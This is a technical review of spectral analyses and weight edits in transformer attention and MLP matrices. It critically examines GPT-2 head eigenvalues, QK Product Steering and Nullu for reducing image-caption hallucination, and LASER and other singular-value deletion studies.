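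Other eigenvalue summaries do not distinguish between heads at all. Jamil and Kapadia examined the score tables that 1,776 heads in five pretrained models produced on real text, and found that every head had an eigenvalue with a positive real part. They interpret this as a sign of instability that normalisation has to contain. Because all the heads share this property, it cannot explain differences in what they do.

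Any summary of the symmetric part also loses the direction of attention. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) proved in *Self-Attention as Transport* that a measure based only on singular values or on the symmetric part gives the same result for a matrix and its transpose. Their theorem concerns attention weights after softmax, but the reasoning also applies to a query–key product, because swapping queries and keys transposes W and leaves S unchanged. Losing the direction matters little for L1H5, since S alone reproduces the pattern, but it matters a lot for some other heads. When Li removed the skew-symmetric part from one induction head in GPT-2, the model's loss on repeated sequences rose from 0.21 to 1.77. None of the summary numbers he tried, including the size of the skew-symmetric part, predicted which heads would depend on it.

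### Necessary in L1H5, present everywhere

Migliarini was right that L1H5 could not behave as it does without negative eigenvalues. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for this assumed that the scores came from S alone. A simpler argument covers the complete score s(x, y), including the skew-symmetric part and the bias terms that GPT-2 adds to queries and keys:

s(x, y) + s(y, x) − s(x, x) − s(y, y) = −(x − y)ᵀS(x − y)

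The bias terms cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The skew-symmetric part drops out because multiplying it on both sides by the same vector, here x − y, gives zero.

Suppose that "red" scores "blue" above itself and "blue" scores "red" above itself. The left-hand side is then positive, so (x − y)ᵀS(x − y) must be negative, which is impossible if S has no negative eigenvalues. L1H5 shows this pattern for many pairs of related words, so its symmetric part must have at least one negative eigenvalue.

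Two negative eigenvalues can make any number of colours score higher with one another than with themselves, and L1H5 has 64. For example, let S have eigenvalues 1, −1 and −1, and give each member of a category the vector (1, r cos θ, r sin θ) with its own angle θ. The first coordinate marks the category, and the other two place its members around a circle of radius r. Every member scores 1 − r² with itself. Two members whose angles differ by δ score 1 − r² cos δ with each other, which is always higher.

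Like L1H5, every other head in GPT-2 small has negative eigenvalues, so each can produce mutual preference between some vectors. For example, if p is an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue λ, the vectors p and −p each score λ with themselves and −λ with each other. L1H5 must therefore be unusual because of how the vectors of actual related words are placed relative to its eigenvectors, not because it has negative eigenvalues.

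### What the edit was bound to do

The same algebra applies to the steering experiment, in which Migliarini multiplied the negative eigenvalues by α. For any vector x, define

m₋(x) = Σ |λᵢ|(pᵢ·x)², summed over the negative λᵢ

The quantity m₋(x) is the amount by which the negative eigenvalues lower token x's score with itself, and it is never negative. Changing the scale factor from 1 to α changes this self-score by (1 − α)m₋(x). Lowering α therefore raises the self-score of every token, or leaves it unchanged if the token has no overlap with the negative directions. This is true in every head, whatever its weights. The diagonal of Migliarini's map therefore had to get brighter, and the same code would brighten the diagonal for any of the other 143 heads.

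Part of the relative effect also follows from algebra. The left-hand side of the identity above measures how much two tokens prefer each other to themselves, summed over both directions. The edit changes it by −(1 − α)m₋(x − y), so lowering α cannot increase it. At α = 0 no negative eigenvalues remain, so no two tokens in any head can both prefer each other to themselves. Setting α = 0 would therefore eliminate mutual preference in L1H5 even if the account of how the head works were otherwise wrong.

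The attention weights are less predictable than the self-scores because scores with other tokens change too. Suppose S is diagonal with entries 1 and −1, and the context contains only x = (1, 0.1) and y = (1, 2). At α = 1, x scores 0.99 with itself and 0.80 with y, so it places 55% of its attention on itself. At α = 0 both scores are 1, so that share drops to 50% even though x's self-score has risen. For y, the same edit raises attention to itself from 2% to 50%. The tokens' combined preference for each other over themselves falls, as it must, but x's own preference for y rises.

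The experiment could still have shown how large m₋(x) is for real tokens, compared with the differences between scores that decide where attention goes, and at what α related words stop preferring each other. The identity gives this threshold for each pair. Their combined preference reaches zero when α equals the positive eigenvalues' contribution to (x − y)ᵀS(x − y) divided by m₋(x − y). If the thresholds for most related pairs were close together, one setting of α would have a similar effect across the whole vocabulary. If they were widely scattered, the edit would reverse the behaviour for some words and barely affect it for others.

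Whether the categories survive is also an empirical matter. Lowering α changes the lead of a related word y over an unrelated word z, as scored by x, by

(1 − α) Σ |λᵢ|(pᵢ·x)(pᵢ·(y − z)), summed over the negative λᵢ

which can be positive or negative. Migliarini's observation that blocks of related words remained visible is therefore a genuine finding about L1H5, unlike the brighter diagonal.

### A measurement that could set L1H5 apart

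A test of the explanation has to use the token vectors as well as the eigenvalues. Let m₊(d) be the counterpart of m₋(d) for the positive eigenvalues, and for any two tokens take the difference of their vectors, d = x − y. The share

r(d) = m₋(d) / (m₋(d) + m₊(d))

shows how much of that difference falls in the head's negative directions, with each direction weighted by the size of its eigenvalue. It runs from 0 to 1 and exceeds ½ exactly when the two tokens prefer each other on balance. If Migliarini's explanation is right, r should be high in L1H5 for pairs such as "red" and "blue", and clearly lower for the same pairs in other heads.

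The comparison should account for how strong each head's negative eigenvalues are overall. A difference vector with no special relation to a head would give an r of roughly ½ if the head's positive and negative eigenvalues were equally strong, less if the positive ones were stronger, and more if the negative ones were. Measuring r for random vectors gives this baseline for each head. Testing differences between unrelated words in L1H5 would also show whether the negative directions separate members of a category in particular or just any two words.

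One can also compute r for the sum of two related vectors. It should be low because the sum keeps what the words share. In the earlier two-dimensional example for L1H5, r is 0 for the sum of x and y and 1 for their difference. Real heads will give values between these.

A value of r above ½ would reveal little by itself, because it restates in terms of eigenvalues that two tokens prefer each other. It matters more whether the same few negative eigenvectors separate colours from one another, months from one another and animals from one another. If they do, L1H5 has a reusable mechanism for distinguishing related tokens, and rescaling those few eigenvectors should have most of the effect of rescaling all 64. If each category instead depends on a different mixture of dozens of eigenvectors, "negative eigenvalues" would be little more than a name for the directions in which the self-scores happen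 to be low. O'Desky's survey doesn't settle which is true because it uses only the weights, and Migliarini's plot doesn't show how the token differences are distributed over the eigenvectors.

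## Reducing invented objects in image descriptions by damping attention components

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often mention objects that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. A model describing a photo of a bed may add a chair because bedrooms often contain one. In June 2026 Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh published QK Product Steering, a method for reducing object hallucination, in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*. The method removes the strongest singular components of the query–key products in a model's middle layers. Unlike Migliarini, they ran the edited heads inside working models and compared the results with those from editing random components. To run the edited heads, they first had to turn each edited product back into weights the network could use.

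### Writing an edited product back into the weights

A network stores Q and K separately, not their product, so anyone who edits the product must find a new Q and K that multiply to give the edited matrix. Such a pair may not exist if the edit raises the rank. For example, rescaling all the negative eigenvalues of GPT-2's head L1H5 by 1.1 or −0.5 gives a symmetric matrix of rank 128, but the product of a Q and K with 64 rows each has rank at most 64.

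Shared keys are another obstacle. To save memory, many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own Q but share one K. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models that Tiwari and colleagues edited, the 28 heads of a layer share four key matrices, so changing K for one head would also alter the scores of six others. *SVD-Attention* replaces both Q and K with shortened versions, so it would need an extension to handle such models.

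Rotary position embeddings complicate matters further. They group the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens, as *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) sets out. The product for tokens i and j is therefore

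QᵀRⱼ₋ᵢK

where Rⱼ₋ᵢ is the combined rotation. This equals QᵀK only at distance zero, so a singular component of QᵀK is generally not a component of the product that applies to two distant tokens.

The unrotated product may still be informative. *SVD-Attention* uses it as a "diagnostic proxy", because rotation cannot make a head read an input direction that Q and K do not already read. Franco and colleagues added rotary embeddings to their toy model and found that the singular vectors of the distance-zero product still matched the known features. Tiwari and colleagues also edit the unrotated product and list position effects among the method's limitations.

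### From singular components to new query weights

The algorithm treats each head separately. It begins by writing Qᵀ = AR₁ and Kᵀ = BR₂, where the columns of A and B are perpendicular and have length 1, and R₁ and R₂ are small square matrices. This gives

QᵀK = A(R₁R₂ᵀ)Bᵀ

The matrix in brackets has the same singular values as the full product, and multiplying its singular vectors by A and B gives the full product's singular vectors. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the algorithm therefore decomposes a 128 × 128 matrix instead of a 3,584 × 3,584 one.

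Tiwari and colleagues then multiply the k components with the largest singular values by α = 1 − d, where the damping d sets the strength of the edit. A damping of 1 removes the components, and a damping of 2 reverses their sign. In the main setting, they remove the top three components of every head in the middle third of the layers.

The last step leaves K alone and changes only Q. If ΔM is the intended change to the product, the change to Q is

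ΔQ = (KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹K(ΔM)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse numerically stable. With λ = 0 and linearly independent rows in K, the new Q reproduces the edited product exactly. Tiwari and colleagues derive the formula as the smallest change to Q that achieves this. When the rows of K are independent, it is also the only one.

The algebra simplifies further. Each singular direction uᵢ on the query side appears in only one component, so removing that component from the product is the same as removing uᵢ from what Q reads:

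Q′ = Q(I − d Σuᵢuᵢᵀ), summed over the chosen components

At d = 1, the querying token's content along the chosen directions has no effect on the edited head. In a model with rotary embeddings, rotation can pair a query direction uᵢ with several key directions when the tokens are distant, and the edit removes all of those pairings. The edit removes exactly the component that the decomposition identified only when the distance is zero.

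A query-only update is less suitable for editing the symmetric part S. Whatever the new Q is, the head can respond only to those directions of the attended token that K already reads. The eigenvectors of S mix directions that Q reads with directions that K reads. Take a head with one dimension whose product is uvᵀ, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. Its symmetric part has an eigenvalue of ½ along u + v. Removing that eigenvalue and leaving everything else alone would give

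¾uvᵀ − ¼vvᵀ − ¼uuᵀ − ¼vuᵀ

The last two terms depend on the attended token's overlap with u, which this K does not capture. The closest a query-only update can come is ¾uvᵀ − ¼vvᵀ. The change from the original uvᵀ is no longer symmetric, so an edit meant for S also changes the skew-symmetric part. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their edits to the separate parts are approximate, but they don't report how closely the new weights match the intended product.

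### Fewer invented objects, mostly in one model

Tiwari and colleagues measured hallucination with CHAIR, a pair of scores from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). CHAIR searches a description for 80 kinds of object and checks each one it finds against human labels and captions for the image. The sentence-level score is the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one absent object. The mention-level score is the percentage of object mentions that refer to absent objects, and lower is better for both scores.

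Each model described 4,946 photographs, always choosing the most probable next token. The edit removed three components per head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B and one in InternVL3-8B. The sentence-level scores were:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.44 | 33.81 | 34.14 |
| Random components | 31.33 | 33.97 | 34.00 |
| Top components | 28.56 | 33.23 | 33.81 |
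| Symmetric part only | 29.53 | 33.43 | 34.10 |
| Skew-symmetric part only | 31.60 | 33.98 | 35.09 |

Removing the top components lowered the score by 9.2% in Qwen, 1.7% in InternVL3 and 1.0% in Pixtral. Tiwari and colleagues report an average reduction of 4.0%, but more than three quarters of that comes from Qwen. They also chose the number of components for the other two models by comparing CHAIR scores. This favours the edit slightly, which matters more when the effects are this small.

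The published confidence intervals, which come from resampling the images, do not cover the main result, the full edit on Qwen, or any result for InternVL3. For Pixtral, the estimated change in the sentence-level score is −0.36 points (95% interval −0.85 to +0.17), so the true change could be zero. Pixtral's mention-level score fell reliably, with a change of −0.83 points (−1.26 to −0.33). On Qwen, the symmetric-only edit produced a change of −2.17 points (−2.95 to −1.33) on 1,000 images. The full edit had a larger effect on nearly five times as many images, so its improvement is very unlikely to be due to the choice of images.

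It is less certain that the improvement depends on these particular components, because the random control removes the same number of components but changes the weights less. Three components chosen at random from a head's 128 hold, on average, 2.3% of the sum of the squared singular values, and the top three always hold at least that much. If the top three held 10%, removing them would change the product about twice as much as removing random ones. A stricter control would make a random change of the same size as the top-three edit. Tiwari and colleagues used a size-matched control when they measured word probabilities, but give no CHAIR score for it.

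The scores are also puzzling. Unedited Qwen's mention-level score is 65.26, about twice its sentence-level score, but in the tables of Rohrbach and colleagues the sentence-level score is always higher. On the 2,000 images for which Tiwari and colleagues report object counts, Qwen named an average of 2.54 of the 80 kinds of object per description. If the scores are correct as labelled, descriptions with any invented object contained more than five on average, while descriptions overall averaged less than one real object. The published examples look nothing like this. If the researchers swapped the two scores, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell only from 65.26% to 63.75%, and the symmetric-only edit raised it slightly, to 65.75%.

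They also report that for 756 images, 15% of the set, the edited Qwen dropped at least one invented object, added no new ones and kept every real object. They do not say how many descriptions got worse, or how many a random edit would have improved by the same standard. Almost any change to the weights will alter some long descriptions, and some of those changes will be improvements by chance.

### The symmetric and skew-symmetric edits

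Editing only the symmetric part gave about two thirds of the full edit's reduction in Qwen and InternVL3, but only about an eighth in Pixtral. Editing only the skew-symmetric part did not reduce the sentence-level score in any of the three models. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that hallucination depends mainly on mutual attention between similar content and that the skew-symmetric part carries no detectable signal.

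Their other results for Qwen cast doubt on the second half of that conclusion. The main skew-symmetric edit, which removed six components, changed the score by only −0.12 on 1,000 images, but removing two changed it by −1.41 and removing twelve by −1.67. These last two figures have no confidence intervals, but they are not much smaller than the −2.17 from the symmetric edit. In a search over 122 settings on 500 images, the best skew-symmetric edit lowered the score to 28.16, slightly below the 28.56 that the full edit reached at its main setting on the whole set. That edit was much stronger, since it reversed ten components, but a part of the product with no influence on hallucination should not produce such a fall at any strength.

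The Pixtral results are inconsistent too. In the main results, the skew-symmetric edit raises the score by 0.95 points, but in the appendix the same edit on the same number of images lowers it by 0.10. Query-only updates also mix the two parts, so the experiment gives only weak evidence about which of them matters.

### Layers, strength and side effects

The edit works only in the middle layers. When Tiwari and colleagues applied it to Qwen's early layers, or to all layers at once, the model stopped producing usable descriptions and named none of the 80 kinds of object. Such descriptions get a perfect CHAIR score because they contain no objects, invented or real. Editing the late layers left the descriptions fluent but raised the score by only 0.09. Editing the middle layers lowered it by 3.04 points on these 2,000 images. The number of objects per description rose from 2.54 to 2.67, so the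 improvement did not come from naming fewer objects.

The early edits were also much larger, so the collapse does not show that early layers have a special role in hallucination. In early layers, the top three components account for up to 36% of the total squared singular values in Qwen and 71% in Pixtral. The share is smallest in the middle third of layers, so Tiwari and colleagues chose to edit there before measuring any effect on hallucination.

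Stronger damping lowered Qwen's score more. For the symmetric-only edit on 1,000 images, scale factors of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 lowered the score by 0.56, 1.02, 1.39 and 2.17 points. The confidence intervals exclude zero for factors of 0.5 and below. The lowest score in the 122-setting search, 24.78, came from reversing the top six components of the full product.

This extra reduction came with lower scores on two tests of general ability: MME, which covers perception and reasoning about images, and MMMU, which uses multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Unedited Qwen scored 2339.2 on MME and 51.56 on MMMU. Reversing the top three components lowered these scores to 2253.5 and 43.78. Removing six components instead lowered them to 2321.0 and 47.11.

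At the main setting, which removes three components, any loss of general ability is harder to determine. Qwen scores 2293.3 on MME in the main results, a loss of 46 points, but 2344.4 in an appendix table labelled as the same setting, a gain of 5. A random edit of Pixtral also lowered its MME score by 46 points, so Qwen's apparent loss could be noise. On MMMU, Qwen fell by 0.78 points and Pixtral fell from 45.44 to 43.11, while the random edit raised Pixtral's score slightly. Tiwari and colleagues describe general ability as broadly preserved, which fits Qwen and InternVL3 better than Pixtral.

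### Attention shifts in layers that nobody edited

To see how the edit works, Tiwari and colleagues took descriptions written by the unedited Qwen and fed each one, with its image, through both the edited and unedited models. They then compared how much attention went to the image. Because the inputs were identical, any difference had to come from the weights.

Attention to the image did not change in layers 0 to 8, which come before the edit. In the nine edited layers, it changed by up to 0.48 percentage points in individual heads, but it rose in 138 heads and fell in 114, so the average barely changed. The clearest effect was in the ten unedited layers that follow, where attention to the image rose in every layer, by about 0.4 points on average and most strongly in layers 19 and 20. The symmetric-only edit produced a similar rise, but the skew-symmetric edit did not.

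Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this small shift accumulates over the roughly 200 tokens of a description. MME and MMMU require only one short answer, which such a shift would rarely change. The explanation is plausible, but their test of individual words does not support it. When they held the preceding text fixed, the edit lowered the log-probability of invented objects' names by 0.004 and that of real objects' names by 0.049. If the edit shifted probability towards what was in the image at every step, the invented names should have had the larger drop. The edited model may produce fewer phrases that lead up to an invented object, which a test with fixed text cannot detect.

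The shift in later layers also weakens the claim that the top components are "the carrier of the hallucination signal". Editing the heads changes what they write to the residual stream, and the later layers respond to that change. Tiwari and colleagues' evidence fits two explanations. The removed components may have encoded expectations about which objects go together, or they may simply be strong, so that removing them disturbs the later layers in a way that happens to increase attention to the image.

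Further experiments could help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could keep the edit but hold the later layers' attention weights at their original values. If the invented objects returned, the reduction would depend on the later shift. Researchers could also leave the middle layers alone and directly raise the later layers' attention to the image. If that reduced hallucination just as much, the removed components would be one of several places to intervene, and there would be no special reason to think the behaviour is located in them. A third experiment could test whether a random edit of equal size produces the same later shift.

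### Finding the directions from data

An earlier method, Nullu, looks for the directions to remove in the model's activations. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, paired each of a set of images with two descriptions, one accurate and one in which GPT-3.5 had replaced real objects with likely but absent ones. At each layer, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each description and subtracted one average from the other. They then applied the singular value decomposition to the table of differences and took the top k directions, which they call the HalluSpace. If the columns of V are these directions, the edit to an MLP weight matrix W is

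W′ = W(I − VVᵀ)

This edit has the same form as the query update in QK Product Steering at d = 1. Both methods stop a weight matrix from responding to a few input directions. QK Product Steering chooses the directions from the weights alone, while Nullu chooses them by comparing accurate and inaccurate descriptions. Nullu also edits a stored matrix directly, so it doesn't have to write back a product.

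Yang and colleagues edited layers 16 to 32 of three older models and tested them on 500 images, with descriptions of at most 64 tokens. The sentence-level CHAIR score fell from 19.5 to 15.2 in LLaVA-1.5, from 30.1 to 21.4 in MiniGPT-4 and from 22.9 to 15.6 in mPLUG-Owl2. The starting scores for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 are those with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step, because the edited versions also used it. These reductions of 22% to 32% are much larger than the 9.2% in Qwen, but the models, images and description lengths differ too much for a direct comparison.

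Translating the removed directions into vocabulary gives words such as "left", "background", "nearby" and "another". Yang and colleagues found that LLaVA also favours such words when the image is distorted, and concluded that the HalluSpace reflects the language model's tendencies when it has little visual evidence. The directions are not very specific to particular layers. In LLaVA, editing only layers 31 and 32 brought the score to 16.4, close to the 15.2 from editing the whole range. The number of directions mattered more. Removing two gave 20.2, four gave 15.2 and eight gave 17.8.

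Later work criticises Nullu for removing too much. Akl, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *HIME*, show a picture of a bed for which Nullu eliminates an invented chair but also stops the model from mentioning the bed. Their method adjusts the strength of the projection in each layer. Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025), in *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, replace complete removal with gradual damping. They measure how strongly accurate and inaccurate descriptions differ along each direction, call this strength λᵢ, and give the direction a scale factor of

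1/(1 + cλᵢ)

with the constant c chosen so that the strongest direction keeps a tenth of its original size. A direction with a tenth of that strength keeps 53%, and one with a hundredth keeps 92%.

These methods differ in which layers they edit most. Akl and colleagues found that attention patterns for accurate and inaccurate descriptions differ most in the middle layers. They take this to mean that those layers are the least prone to hallucination, and so edit them least. Tiwari and colleagues found that their edit helped only in the middle layers. Both results can be correct, since one method changes MLP weights and the other changes query weights, in different models. If so, the depth at which an edit works best depends partly on the kind of edit, and is not enough to show where in the model hallucination begins.

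## Removing the largest or smallest singular values

QK Product Steering removes strong singular components to suppress an error. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) had earlier removed weak components, and some language models then answered questions more accurately.

### LASER

Sharma and colleagues call their method LASER, short for layer-selective rank reduction. Each edit specifies a type of matrix, a layer and the fraction of singular components to keep. It leaves the strongest components unchanged and scales the rest by 0. Because it is hard to predict which edit will help, the researchers tried many on 20% of a dataset, chose the one that gave the highest accuracy and tested it on the other 80%.

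The best single edit raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, from 13.1% to 24.0% on CounterFact, a set of factual questions such as what someone's native language is. The gains came mainly from removing components of MLP matrices in later layers. Removing components from early MLPs made the model worse, while attention matrices could lose most of theirs with little effect. Edits to MLP input matrices also slightly raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, from 4.8 to 5.0 on GPT-J's training data.

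Most of the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after the edit concerned facts that are rare in its training data. Before the edit, it had often answered them with a common word such as "the" or "of". To find out what the deleted components contribute, Sharma and colleagues kept only those components and removed the rest. The model then gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the full matrix encodes several answers, and that the conflict between them produces a common word.

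Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer a more specific explanation, arguing that MLPs learn which words commonly follow which, and that these associations can outweigh an answer that depends on the rest of the text. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger was followed half the time by a fixed filler token and otherwise by a token that the model could identify only from earlier in the sequence. The trained model predicted the filler with a probability of about 0.5. Without its second MLP, it predicted the correct, context-dependent token with a probability of about 0.98.

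A LASER edit had a similar effect on Pythia-1B given the prompt "Madrid is located in". The probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027, and that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300. If Chen and colleagues are right, the deleted components help to predict ordinary text, where "the" is often the correct next word, and are not noise. This would also explain the rise in perplexity.

The benefit varies greatly between tasks. GPT-J's accuracy at inferring a person's gender from a short biography rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its accuracy on HotPotQA, a set of harder open-ended questions, went from 19.6% to 19.5%. The benefit can also depend on how the edit is chosen. In *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for GPT-J over 504 possible edits (28 layers, two MLP matrices per layer and nine amounts of deletion). On one reasoning task, the unedited model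 scored 37.1%, and the edit chosen using 20% of the data scored 38.3%. When they chose using only 100 random examples from that same 20%, the chosen edit scored 62.6%. Both searches had the same candidates, so the first gain was small because the search picked a poor edit.

### Small singular values that matter

Deleting small singular values can also do harm. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, divided each matrix's singular values into tenths by size and deleted one tenth at a time from every matrix of a given type in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Deleting the largest tenth always raised perplexity sharply. In query, key and value matrices, the harm shrank as the deleted values got smaller. In MLP matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting a tenth from the middle.

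Deleting a component changes the output by σ(v·x), so a small singular value can still matter if the activations x overlap strongly with its input direction v. Staats and colleagues found that in these MLP matrices, the input directions with the smallest singular values line up with principal directions of the activations, as do those with the largest, while those in the middle mostly do not. The smallest values lie below the range a random matrix of the same shape would produce, which suggests that training shrank them and that they are not simply left over from the random starting weights.

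Staats and colleagues reconcile their findings with LASER by proposing that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning barely changed the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply.

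This does not show that the small values were unimportant beforehand, because fine-tuning could have repaired the damage. The Pythia model had not been fine-tuned, and its smallest MLP values still mattered. The difference between the studies' results may have more to do with where they deleted components. LASER searches for the one matrix where deletion helps most, while Staats and colleagues deleted components from every layer at once.

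Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found another way weak components can matter. The unembedding is the last matrix in the network, so no later layer can compensate for a change. In ten models, Xu took the final activation vector and replaced its part along the weakest 5% of the unembedding's directions with an average value. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they altered the next-token probabilities and the loss several times as much.

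This is because most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to any one prediction. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%. Raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the split to 73% and 27%. The same shift between two very unlikely words barely changes the prediction. Xu found that the weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

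A gentler edit changes the balance between strong and weak components without deleting any. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, replaced each singular value σ in two MLP matrices of every layer with

σ′ = g (σ/g)¹⁺ᵃ

where g is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A negative a flattens the spectrum and a positive a makes it steeper. At a = −0.15, a component ten times as strong as g gets a scale factor of 0.71, and one a tenth as strong gets 1.41.

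This flattening raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 32.4% to 55.1% when the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning steps. LASER would suggest the opposite, since flattening strengthens the weak components. On harder maths problems with the same instruction, the model's best setting, a = +0.10, added only 1.6 points. When the prompt allowed reasoning, no setting beat the unedited model on those harder problems. Luan and colleagues chose each best setting using the same scores they report, without a separate test set, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. The 22.7-point gain on GSM8K is too large to be due to chance, but it does not establish a general rule about which end of the spectrum supports reasoning.

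### Deleting the strongest 1%

Staats and colleagues had already shown that deleting the largest tenth of singular values is harmful. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, studied the largest singular values with far more controls. They deleted only the top 1% of singular directions, rounding up, in selected layers. An attention head with 128 dimensions therefore loses two directions from each of its query and key matrices.

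The edit deletes few directions, but they account for 31% to 41% of the sum of squared singular values (often called the energy), depending on the model.

The experiments covered three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and one instruction-tuned model, Phi-3-Mini. Layers were selected using only their weights, and each had to meet two conditions. A curve fitted to the layer's largest singular values had to have an exponent below 2.5, which indicates that a few values are well above the rest. The energy ratio between the layer's strongest and weakest directions also had to exceed the model's median. The layers that met both conditions were 16–24 in Llama, 15–23 in Mistral, 20–31 in Qwen and 13–21 in Phi.

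Shihab and colleagues fixed the rule before measuring behaviour, so they could not pick the layers that happened to give the largest effect, as a LASER search does. But showing that these layers are special would require making the same edit in layers that did not meet the rule.

The main edit deletes directions from the query and key matrices separately. In Llama, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 57.8% to 32.7%, a loss of 25.1 points. The loss was 29.8 points when the model's answer was taken to be the most common of five sampled answers. The table shows average scores on GSM8K and four other benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), DROP (reading comprehension), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and MMLU (academic subjects).

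| Edit to Llama-3.1-8B | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | – |
| Delete the strongest 1% | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| Delete the weakest 1% | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Random change with the same singular values | 54.8 | 3.1 |
| Noise outside the strongest directions, matched for activation size | 54.4 | 3.5 |
| Delete the strongest 1% and put equally strong random components in their place | 50.9 | 7.0 |

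Deleting the weakest 1% shows that the loss does not come simply from removing that number of directions. But this is a weak test, because those directions hold less than 0.1% of the energy. In a stricter test, deleting the weaker half of the spectrum left GSM8K accuracy practically unchanged at 57.9%. This doesn't contradict LASER or Staats and colleagues, whose notable results for weak components came from MLPs.

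Deleting components also reduces the matrix's norm. To test whether this caused the drop in accuracy, Shihab and colleagues multiplied the remaining components by about 1.24 to restore the original norm. GSM8K accuracy was 31.9%, slightly lower than without rescaling, so the reduced norm does not explain the drop.

The random control subtracts components with the same singular values as the deleted ones but random input and output directions, so the two changes have the same rank, energy and largest singular value. This rules out the explanation that any change of that size to the weights would do as much damage. The control is stricter than the one in Tiwari and colleagues' captioning experiment, which matched only the number of components.

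The random control adds about as much energy to the matrix as the deletion removes, because the random directions it subtracts barely overlap with the existing weights. The two edits may also affect the activations very differently. If typical inputs overlap strongly with the top directions and weakly with random ones, deleting the top directions changes the output much more than a random edit of the same size.

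The activation-matched control is meant to address this. Shihab and colleagues added noise outside the strongest directions and adjusted its strength until the typical activation size and logit variance roughly matched those after the deletion. They rejected any noise that missed either target by more than 5%. The average loss was only 3.5 points, which suggests that a change in overall scale alone does not cause the damage.

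It is unclear how the researchers achieved this match. Deleting singular components can only shrink a matrix's output for a given input, while adding unrelated noise normally enlarges it. The two could agree if the researchers measured activations where the edited matrices contribute little, but then the match would be weak. The published formula does not specify where they measured activations.

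The last row of the table is the hardest to explain. Shihab and colleagues conclude from it that the learned directions matter, since moving the energy to random directions lowers the score by 7.0 points and the random change alone lowers it by 3.1. But moving the energy deletes exactly the same learned directions as the main edit, which lowers the score by 22.8 points. If the absence of those directions caused that drop, adding random components should not recover 15.8 points. Either the random components restore something that does not depend on the learned directions, or the description of the control is inaccurate. The rescaling test makes it unlikely that they restore overall size. Until someone resolves this, the experiment gives good evidence that the main edit is unusually damaging, but weaker evidence that the damage depends on which directions it removes.

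In all 20 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, deleting the top directions did more harm than the average of five random changes, and 18 of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The exceptions were Mistral on MMLU, with a difference of 4.2 points (95% interval −0.8 to 9.1), and Phi on ARC-Challenge, with 3.5 points (−1.4 to 8.3). The intervals account for uncertainty from the sample of test questions, but not from the sample of five random changes.

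The effect also persisted in an instruction-tuned version of Llama, where GSM8K accuracy fell from 79.1% to 55.6%, compared with 77.8% after a random change.

### Query–key, value–output and MLP edits

Shihab and colleagues also deleted the top 1% from other matrices in the same Llama layers. The next table shows the points lost on each benchmark and the rise in perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

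| Edited matrices | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | DROP | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrices (matched) | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | +0.05 |
| Query and key | 25.1 | 18.6 | 24.1 | 15.2 | 13.8 | +0.10 |
| Value and output | 14.7 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 | +0.08 |
| MLP | 17.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 15.6 | +0.14 |
| All of these | 32.4 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 24.9 | 25.1 | +0.22 |

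The query–key edit does the most harm on three benchmarks and the MLP edit on the other two. The effects overlap, since editing everything at once reduces performance by much less than the sum of the separate losses. The results therefore do not show that reasoning is located in the query–key product, and Shihab and colleagues do not claim this. The comparison between matrix types is also imperfect, because 1% of the directions holds a different amount of energy in each type.

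Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The query–key edit lowers Llama's MMLU score by 13.8 points in this comparison but by 26.9 in the full list of model and benchmark results, and the GSM8K drop is given in one place as 25.8. The contrast with random changes holds despite these discrepancies, but ranking the matrices by differences of a few points is risky.

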